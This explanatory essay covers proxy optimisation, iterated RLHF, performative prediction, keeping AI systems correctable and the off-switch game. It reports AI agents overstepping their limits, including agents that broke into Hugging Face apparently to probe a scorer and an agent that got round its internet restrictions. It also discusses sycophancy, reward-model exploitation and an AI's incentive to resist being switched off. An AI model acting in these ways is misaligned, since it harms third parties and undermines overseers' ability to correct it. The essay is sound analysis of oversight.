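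Developers also report scores on tests they keep private. OpenAI announced 73.1% for GPT‑5.5 on its internal "Expert-SWE", compared with 68.5% for the previous model. A private test is much less likely to leak into training data. But as Ganhotra points out, nobody outside OpenAI can check the test's problems, and OpenAI gave no scores for rival models. The developer also trains the model and decides which scores to announce, so it may tune the model to its own test without anyone noticing.

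Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail. It would list the problems reviewers removed, the unstated details the tests require and the steps taken against leaks, and would add a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual problems, so other developers could not simply delete the faulty ones and recalculate their scores. With those verdicts, Pro might have needed a repair instead of another replacement.

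### Which replacements removed the fault

Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero is the best-supported repair in the three histories, and also one of the smallest. Facebook's staff knew which signal was causing harm, changed it, and looked at misinformation and violence as well as MSI. Ranking by watch time probably also achieved its narrower aim of discouraging misleading thumbnails, since a video that people abandon after ten seconds gains little when the ranking counts minutes. However, YouTube has published no controlled test of viewers' satisfaction before and after 2012.

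Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric reduced passive viewing, as the company wanted, but its points for comments and reshares gave publishers a reason to start arguments. Replacing the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro also had mixed results. OpenAI found contamination rarer and milder in Pro, and no model could recite a complete repair. But faulty tests were probably at least as common in Pro. About 16% of Verified's problems were known to be faulty, and estimates for Pro range from 15% to 34%. OpenAI had used human reviewers for Verified and Scale had used them for Pro, so human review before release was evidently not enough to prevent faulty tests.

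Valued watchtime, which uses viewers' star ratings from surveys, is a more sensible measure than watch time. But the evidence can't show whether adopting it helped, because YouTube hasn't published how often people regret what they watched, either before or after the change. It could find out by asking an audit sample of viewers about the videos they watched the previous week.

Facebook's and Scale's evidence for their new measures came from before anyone was optimising for them. Facebook's survey covered comments written when comments counted for less, and Scale's reviewers checked problems that no model had yet been trained to solve. A trial before launch can't avoid this problem entirely. But a company can introduce the new criterion for part of its service, wait for publishers or developers to adapt, and audit the results again before it drops the old one.

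## When repeated replacement settles and when it does not

A company that keeps replacing its criterion, as YouTube and Facebook have, needs to know whether the cycle will end and, if so, whether it will end in a good state. The answer depends heavily on whether anyone can observe the goal while the cycle runs. It also depends on how strongly the system affects the data it learns from, and whether people adapt to each new measure.

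### Switching between two proxies

A small extension of Neth's two-feature example shows how a cycle can work. In the original example, optimising the proxy, x, from (3, 3) raises the goal, x + y, to a peak of about 6.58 near (3.58, 3), where the search reaches the resource limit. If the managers switch the proxy to y at that moment, the search moves along the limit, lowering x to raise y.

| x | y | Goal (x + y) |
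|---|---|---|
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1.00 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The goal climbs to about 6.64, the best feasible value, where x equals y. It then falls again unless someone stops the search. The new proxy does not help in deciding when to stop, because y rises in every row of the table.

The managers therefore need a way to detect falls in the goal. Suppose their audits can detect only falls of 0.5 or more, and they switch proxies whenever they detect one. The search eventually swings between about (3.95, 2.20) and (2.20, 3.95), and the goal moves between 6.14 and 6.64. If the audits can detect a fall of 0.1, the goal stays between 6.54 and 6.64. The search never settles, but the goal always stays above its starting value of 6.

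Now suppose there are no audits and the managers switch proxies every January, which gives each search time to finish. The system alternates between (4.25, 0) and (0, 4.25), so the goal ends every year at 4.25. Each year, that year's proxy rises from 0 to 4.25 and the dashboard shows a success.

Switching late does no lasting damage in this example because the search can rebuild whichever feature it reduced. But if y stands for customers' files or experienced staff, making y the new proxy won't bring back what the company has already lost.

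### Choosing each proxy from the current state

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which a changing proxy keeps improving the goal. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much a small increase in the feature adds to the goal, per unit of resources used. At (3.58, 3), the sensitivity is about 0.12 for x and 0.18 for y, so the next proxy should be y. At the best state, both are about 0.14, so switching gains nothing.

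They prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, then close to the current state, any change that raises the proxy also raises the goal. This requires the search to be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only when that is needed to raise one the proxy counts. An inefficient search could greatly reduce an omitted feature for a tiny gain on the proxy, so the safest policy is to switch the system off immediately.

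The search must also move only a short distance between the times people review the proxy. From (3.58, 3), the best state is about 0.42 units away. A search that covers two units between reviews will have passed (2, 4), where the goal is back at 6.

Even then, the improvement can stop short of the best state. To guarantee reaching it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the proxy to contain the most and the least sensitive features, and the search to leave all the others unchanged. Their content recommender, where the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100, shows how well this can work.

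| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Optimising four incomplete proxies one after another reaches the best possible total of 20, whereas optimising a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement ends at 14.1. But the second of the four proxies already includes community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

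Neth makes this objection in general terms. To follow the procedure, the designers must be able to measure every feature, because the next proxy may have to include any of them. They must also know how much each feature contributes to the goal, and they must hold the omitted features constant, which is difficult for features they can't observe. Designers who could do all this would have little reason to use a proxy. Neth also considers the proof's compactness assumption too strong.

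Neth's own rule needs much less information, because the designers only have to know whether the goal is rising or falling. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop if the goal falls, look for a better proxy and start again. The rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even improve on the starting point, since the goal may fall as soon as they begin. Neth also mentions that an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a proxy that it knows is failing.

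This is weaker than a guarantee, but closer to what a company can do. Neth applies the same reasoning to tests of machine intelligence. Critics who set a harder test after a machine passes the old one are accused of moving the goalposts. Neth argues that moving them is often reasonable if the test was only ever a proxy for intelligence.

### When a model changes its own data

Some cycles run without anyone choosing a new criterion. For example, a company may retrain its model every month on fresh data that partly reflect what last month's model did. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when such retraining settles in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

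Predictive policing is a convenient example. Suppose residents of a district report ten offences a month, wherever the police patrol. The software forecasts how many offences the records will show, and the police send patrols in proportion to the forecast. For each offence in the forecast, the patrols add e offences to the records. Next month's records, and so the retrained forecast, are

new forecast = 10 + e × old forecast

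| Round | Forecast if e = 0.5 | Forecast if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

When e is 0.5, the forecast's distance from 20 halves in every round. A forecast of 20 produces exactly 20 recorded offences, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. When e is 1.2, each extra offence in the forecast adds more than one to the records, and the forecasts and records grow until the police run out of patrols.

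Their general condition for settling is

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes slightly. γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its best value, and β is the upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. After each retraining, the model's distance from the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. For a forecast that minimises squared error, as in the policing example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1.

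Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if ε is at least γ/β. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't generally have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the problem so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

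A team can estimate its own feedback with an experiment. If the team raises the forecast by ten in a few randomly chosen districts and the records there rise by five, e is about 0.5. It is safer to learn this before automating the retraining.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Suppose a second district has just as much crime, but its residents distrust the police and report only five offences a month. With e at 0.5, the forecasts settle at 20 in the first district and 10 in the second. Both match the records exactly, and the first district gets twice as many patrols indefinitely. Further retraining can't correct this, because the error comes from offences missing from the records.

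A model can also be stable and still perform badly on the data it produces itself. A model is *performatively optimal* if its loss on that data is the lowest any model can achieve on its own data, and a stable model may not meet this standard. Perdomo and colleagues had found that stable models can come close to this optimum, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that in some problems the only stable model is the worst one available. In the paper's example, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is guaranteed to converge in that range, so it leads to the worst model.

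A hypothetical music app shows how this can happen. Each week it gives a minor genre s slots in a listener's playlist, and the listener's interest grows with exposure, to 0.8 × s. The value to the listener is s × interest − s²/2, where s²/2 is the value lost by displacing other music. If the app treats last month's interest as fixed, the best number of slots equals that interest. Starting from ten slots, the app measures an interest of 8 and cuts the genre to eight slots. Interest then drops to 6.4, so the app cuts again.

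| Slots | Interest | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 6.4 | 5.12 | 12.3 |
| 0 (eventually) | 0 | 0 |

Every cut is the right response to last month's data, but the listener ends up with the least valuable playlist. Keeping ten slots would have been better. If interest had been only 0.4 × s, the genre would have had a negative value at any number of slots, and dropping it would have been correct. Retraining ends at zero slots in both cases. To tell them apart, the app would have to give some randomly chosen listeners more of the genre for several months and measure how their interest changed.

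### Refreshing a reward model between rounds

Developers of language models often replace the criterion during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a language model against a reward model. The reward model was trained only on the old language model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the new model's answers drift away from them. To correct this, developers can collect human comparisons of some of the new answers, train a new reward model and run another round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models as systems in which this repeated process has proved effective.

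Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much repeated replacement helps. In each of four rounds, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 million, or sometimes 160 million, parameters on these choices, then optimised the language model against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

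Refreshing the reward model helped with every method the researchers tried. The fourth round consistently gave the best results, although most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained with every method. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative when optimisation took the language model beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In later rounds that restarted from the original language model, the score stayed positive even beyond that point.

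Of the three design choices that affected the results, the most effective was to train each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, worked less well. Part of this advantage probably comes from the amount of data, since the pooled set is four times as large by the fourth round. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also led to substantial improvement, so fresh answers must have helped too. A single round with 4,000 comparisons would be a useful baseline.

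Combining old and new reward models made less difference. Averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooling the data.

The third choice was where the language model should start in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option, although it discards earlier progress. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the latest model with its earlier starting point gave steady improvement on average, but could not repair the worst runs. A better criterion may therefore be of little use to a company that applies it to an already damaged model.

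Wolf and colleagues also found that the average scores of the small reward model and the gold model moved closer together over successive rounds, but the full distributions of the scores still drifted apart when optimisation went far enough. A developer who compares only averages could miss this remaining fault.

The experiments used small models and a simulated judge whose answers were consistent and unaffected by fatigue. They support refreshing the reward model, but the finding that gains shrink after three rounds may not hold for large commercial systems.

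### When new training data make things worse

Pooling old and new comparisons can also stop the language model from going back and forth. Suppose the best answers are 350 words long, and quality falls steadily on either side. The original model writes between 100 and 200 words, and the reward model is so simple that it can only learn whether longer or shorter answers are better. From the first comparisons, it learns that longer is better, and the next language model writes between 500 and 600 words. If the developers discard the old comparisons, the new reward model learns that shorter is better and sends the language model back to where it started. Trained on both sets, the simple reward model would favour neither longer nor shorter answers overall. A more flexible one could learn that the best length is somewhere in between.

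Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a more damaging cycle. The language model finds answers that the reward model overrates. The next reward model is then trained on those answers, which can reinforce the error. In experiments with small neural networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

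They trace the problem to a missing term. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, even though today's answers will help to shape tomorrow's reward model. A language model that took this into account would maximise

current score + the answer's effect on future scores

To estimate the second term, Gauthier and colleagues calculate how training on an answer would shift the reward model's parameters, and how much that shift would raise or lower the average score. If the judges are accurate, exploiting an overrated answer leads to a correction and lower scores later, so including the term discourages the exploitation. Calculating the term exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so they use an approximation. They report that it prevented the collapse in controlled settings and with a language model of about a billion parameters.

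The argument relies on accurate corrections. If a language model can mislead its judges, then training it to consider their future scores could reward it for misleading them. Gauthier and colleagues' basic analysis assumes that the reward model learns from the true value of each answer, so it doesn't cover this case.

Their result is compatible with the improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw, although the two seem to conflict. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping old comparisons and restarting from the original model, both of which limit how far one round's mistakes can spread. Their worst results came from continuing with a model that had already overoptimised.

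Other researchers try to update the reward model without collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the existing comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble what the current model writes. Their method did significantly better than standard ones on summarisation and chatbot data, but it can't supply information about a kind of answer that nobody has judged.

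*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates to the reward model during training, using feedback from the language model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates both models at every step, using groups of answers the current language model has just written. These methods keep the reward model up to date with the answers it has to score, but it can still be wrong about what people want. To check that, a developer still needs some judgements from outside the training loop.

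### The proxy treadmill

Publishers, job applicants and software suppliers also adapt to a measure, and a new measure gives them something new to adapt to. The biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig called the resulting arms race the *proxy treadmill*. McCoy and Haig's main example, as John and colleagues retell it, comes from early pregnancy. The mother's body originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival even if they were unhealthy. Over many rounds, mothers required more of it and embryos evolved to produce enormous amounts.

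John and colleagues expect three effects wherever this happens. *Instability* means no measure stays reliable for long, because the search for ways to exploit it never stops. *Escalation* means everyone produces more of the same signal and the required level rises, as with school grades or the number of papers an academic must publish. *Elaboration* means the measure gets more complicated. For example, embryos' hormones changed chemically so that they lasted longer in the blood, and universities that can no longer tell applicants apart by grades start looking at their hobbies.

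Repeatedly replacing a measure can produce progress even if the process never settles. John and colleagues cite the long contest between drug companies and regulators, in which companies found ways around the rules and regulators wrote new ones. The contest didn't end, but each round left patients better protected, and medicines are now far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

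Some measures stay in use long after they have stopped being informative, partly because whoever abandons them first is put at a disadvantage. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. An AI developer that stopped publishing a benchmark score that was no longer informative could face the same problem if customers still compared models by it.

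A poor measure may also be worth keeping when a better one is expensive. The people who choose the measure may suffer little when it fails, though John and colleagues argue that pressure from above limits this. Suppose a sales department judges its staff by the number of calls they make, and the staff keep their calls short to fit in more. Revenue falls, and the department's managers have a reason to change the measure because they have revenue targets of their own. But this pressure protects only what the higher-level measure covers. If short calls annoyed customers without reducing revenue, nobody in the company would be under pressure to stop them.

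### When a signal stays reliable

Biologists have proposed two main ways for a signal to stay reliable under this pressure. An *index* signal is caused so directly by the underlying quality that nobody can fake it. A *costly* signal can be faked in principle, but producing it is less of a burden for those who have the quality.

A help-desk supplier could send a costly signal by promising to pay £20 for every closed ticket whose problem remains unfixed. For every 1,000 tickets, the spring assistant closed 70 without fixing the problem, so the promise would cost £1,400. The autumn assistant closed 360 without fixing the problem, which would cost £7,200. If the supplier earns £5,000 per 1,000 tickets, it can afford the promise only with the spring assistant. A high number of closed tickets is not a signal of this kind, because the autumn assistant closes more tickets despite being worse.

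The promise stops being informative if few customers claim. If only a quarter do, the autumn assistant costs the supplier £1,800, and the supplier can make the same promise and still earn a profit. A buyer would therefore want an audit to trigger payment automatically.

Index signals can also fail. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and biologists have often treated the colour as a reliable sign of health because the pigments are hard to obtain or closely linked to the animal's metabolism. John and colleagues point out that some male fish now make a different pigment that may be easier to produce. Some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment, and females can't always tell the difference in either case.

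Researchers disagree about how common reliable signals are. John and colleagues observe that the answer often depends on which parts of a system a model assumes have reached equilibrium. *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (2024), a commentary on their article, also attributes the disagreement to assumptions. It sorts the models by what they assume about the effects of Goodhart's law to identify those in which a treadmill should appear. The strength of a proof that honest signals can last therefore depends on whether it makes a sound assumption about what cheats can do.

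### Rules for a series of criteria

Each new measure should be hard to raise without serving the goal. For example, the help desk could count a fix only if the customer's software reports no errors for a month. Closing tickets early and hiding the contact button would not raise this number, but the assistant could still raise it by telling customers to switch off error reporting. Before adopting any measure, the engineers should list the easiest ways to raise it dishonestly and block the ones they can.

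The company also needs an evaluator that plays no part in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a simple way to check a language model by scoring the same answers with the reward model used in training and with a separate one. A growing gap between the scores suggests that the language model is exploiting quirks of the reward model used in training. Wolf and colleagues found that averages can hide such a gap, so it makes sense to look closely at the highest-scoring answers.

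Repeated replacement can gradually make a held-out evaluator less reliable. Suppose a team tries twelve new criteria, audits 300 customers for each, and keeps the one that scores best. If all twelve really leave 80% of customers with a working product, the winner will appear to reach almost 84% by luck. After several years of such choices, the team has in effect been optimising for the audit. It should confirm each winner on new customers and occasionally have different people design the audit.

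Using several proxies together helps if they cover different parts of the goal. In the two-feature example, a search that always tries to raise the smaller of x and y goes straight to the best state, with no switching. If the recommender's designers can measure everything except well-being and divide the resources equally among the other three features, each reaches about 5.8. The total is 17.3, compared with 14.1 from two features, but well-being still ends at zero, so the audit has to check it separately.

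The managers should decide when to stop before they start, because once a new criterion is in use, the people who chose it will have reasons to explain away a bad result. A written rule might require staff to check 290 fixes a month, which is usually enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. If the results are significantly worse than in spring, staff check a second sample within a week. If that confirms the fall, the company restores the last version that passed rather than continuing from the failing one. The rule should name the person who carries it out.

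The rule should also limit how fast the system can change. If an audit takes a month and a newly tuned version is released every week, three more will have gone out before anyone knows whether the first was any good. The engineers can still test new ideas on saved tickets as often as they like, but customers should get a new version only after the previous one has passed its audit.

The managers need a rule for when to stop replacing the measure. If the last two replacements each cost £50,000 and neither produced a gain the audits could detect, the company would probably do better to keep the current measure, stop tuning the assistant and spend the money on more audits.

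## Keeping AI systems correctable

The help desk's managers now have a written rule for restoring the last good version and a named person to carry it out. The rule works only if staff notice a failure in time, someone is able and willing to act, customers have something to fall back on, and the assistant does not obstruct the change. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three seem to be met.

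### Noticing before the damage is permanent

How quickly a company has to notice a failure depends on what the failure destroys. Suppose the assistant goes wrong the day after a monthly audit, and staff need a week after the next audit to confirm its result. The company would then take about five weeks to restore the old version. At 1,000 tickets a week, and with the autumn loss of at least 184 working products per 1,000 tickets, about 920 more customers would have a broken product by then. Most of them can write in again. Five weeks would be far too long if the assistant were giving advice on data recovery, because bad advice can destroy data permanently.

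Outsiders sometimes notice an AI system's misbehaviour before its developer does. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's *agents* (language models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

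It is easier to find out what an AI system did than why it did it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would also like *ablation tests*, in which developers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Investigators would depend on the developer for most of this. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update included no ablation test.

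### What can keep a bad proxy in place

People may see that an AI system is failing and still leave it running. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes five factors that would make a whole society more likely to get stuck with AI systems that optimise poor proxies.

The first is short-term incentives combined with a collective action problem. A police chief who drops a cheap predictive tool because it is biased may see reported crime rise and lose the job to someone who would have kept the tool. Each department does better by continuing to use the tool, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Princeton faced the same problem when it tried to halt grade inflation on its own.

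Clarke's second factor is regulatory capture. People who profit from a proxy have money to defend it. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules.

The third is uncertainty about whether anything is wrong. Defenders of a system can point to rising figures, because the system is optimising them, while critics may have only a vague sense that things are getting worse. It is also harder for competitors to agree to stop when people disagree about how serious a problem is.

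Dependency also makes a system harder to give up. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse. People would probably try to modify the grid and look for flaws in the research, but they wouldn't give up electricity. Dependency grows as people lose skills. If AI systems did most medical and legal work, for example, countries would probably close many of their medical and law schools, and would then have few people able to take the work back.

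The last factor is opposition from the AI systems. Switching a system off usually lowers its score, so a sufficiently capable system optimising that score has an incentive to prevent it. The system might make the figures look so good that nobody wants to intervene, or act directly against the people who do. Clarke thinks the first three factors mostly delay a correction, while dependency and opposition could make the failure permanent.

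Clarke finds historical examples of each factor. Climate change involved the first three, since companies that burned less fossil fuel risked losing business to those that burned more, oil firms lobbied against regulation, and scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s. In the agricultural revolution, farming may have made people less healthy, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers. After some generations, the farmers had too many people and too few of the old skills to return to foraging. In New Zealand, Māori tribes that traded land for guns had good reason to, because tribes without guns suffered devastating attacks. But the trade gave British settlers land and influence, which they later used to take much of the remaining land through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

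These cases make lock-in plausible, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is, because Clarke chose cases that had ended in lock-in. Clarke calls this evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same factors were present but people still corrected the problem.

The policing example is also weaker than it looks. In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asks whether people would really prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias to less crime, lower costs and an algorithm's bias. Clarke concedes the point but replies that choosing the algorithm in one case could entrench it or set a precedent for others. A company can consider that risk when it decides. If adopting an assistant saves £100,000 a year but doubles the cost of returning to human staff, the business case should include both figures.

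People tend to ignore damage that builds up slowly, as with the climate, and very fast damage leaves no time to respond. Clarke therefore suggests writing down in advance what the early warnings would look like, so that people who later see one can't easily explain it away.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show how users can come to depend on a single product. In August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

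OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. A longer transition addresses the first concern. The second is harder, because the style people wanted to keep was close to the flattery that OpenAI had rolled back in April.

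On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share probably understates how many people wanted it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers and most ChatGPT users don't pay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people.

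Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o rather than accept its retirement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A psychologist in the article attributed their difficulty in letting go partly to "feel-good hormones". OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that after the company withdrew the model from ChatGPT, it stayed available to software developers through the *API*, the service that lets other programs send requests to OpenAI's models.

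OpenAI gave low usage, not harm, as its reason for the final retirement, so the episode doesn't clearly show whether a company will correct a proxy failure. The users' objections were also reasonable, because someone who has spent a year building a way of working around one model loses something real when it disappears. But if ratings had rewarded a model for agreeing with people, and some of them had grown attached to it for that reason, the proxy failure would have created a group of customers with a strong interest in preventing the repair. Those customers would have been telling the truth when they said they were satisfied. This resembles Clarke's fifth factor, opposition, except that the AI system contributes to it only by being pleasant to talk to.

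OpenAI's experience suggests that companies should announce a withdrawal early and run the old and new systems side by side for a fixed period. Managers should also ask before launch who would object if they switched the system off. If almost everyone would object within a week, the company needs a better replacement plan than it would for a system nobody would miss.

### The pauses of 2026

A better test of willingness is whether a company will stop when stopping is expensive. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

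On 20 September, another agent got round the limits on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving software tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

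These decisions are evidence that a developer will accept delay. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and acted before the public had the model. The August pause is less reassuring, because the next reported escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so whatever the company changed in August was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI has said it will resume the paused training when it is confident in its additional safeguards, but it makes that judgement itself.

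Competition may also weaken this willingness. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the police chief's problem again, because a pause under such a policy is least likely when the race is closest. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

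### Keeping something to fall back on

A fallback is easy to lose because it looks wasteful while the main system works. Suppose the help desk gets 1,000 tickets a week and one person can answer 50, so running it without the assistant takes 20 people. If the company has kept only eight and needs 12 weeks to hire and train the rest, switching the assistant off creates a backlog of about 7,200 tickets. Managers who expect that backlog will find reasons to leave a faulty assistant running.

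The company could instead permanently send a random tenth of all tickets to human staff, which would take two people's time. Those tickets would keep the staff in practice, show whether the assistant was still doing better than people, and give new employees something to learn from. Two people couldn't run the whole desk, so the company would also need a list of which tickets to answer first and an agreement with an agency for temporary staff. A rehearsal is the only reliable way to find out whether all this works. If the company switches the assistant off for one quiet afternoon every three months, it will discover problems such as missing passwords and outdated instructions when they do little harm.

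An older model can also serve as a fallback, as it did for ChatGPT in April 2025. The company should keep testing it on recent tickets, because a model without information about this year's products may be worse than the faulty one it replaces. The company also needs to know who controls the old version. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can keep using some older models, but only for a limited transition period. A customer that relies on this access still depends on the supplier it may need protection from.

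### The off-switch game

The remaining condition is that the system does not work against the change. A system could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't finish most tasks while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that simply maximises expected value would leave its off switch alone.

The game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to her.

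Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Taking it at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows the true value and never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone.

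Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result holds because the human's decision depends on the action's value. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever the action was worth, the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off and would have no reason to welcome it.

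Now let the human make the wrong choice at a rate e, whichever way the truth lies. Good actions go ahead less often, and some bad ones slip through:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that expects the action to be good should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The more confident the robot is, the lower the human's error rate must be for waiting to be the better choice.

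| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an unerring human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The bottom row describes a machine that treats its proxy as the goal. It gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, even if that human never makes mistakes, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to act without asking. If the help desk's assistant planned this way and was certain that the company wanted closed tickets, it would treat a manager's attempt to switch it off as a mistake. If it were unsure whether closures mattered, it would have a reason to find out what the manager knows.

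Deferring is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also point out that human errors are not all alike. In their model, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth U is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

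where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 2, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 38% of the time, but one worth 10 less than 1% of the time. Errors like these do much less to discourage waiting than a constant error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

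### Why uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference

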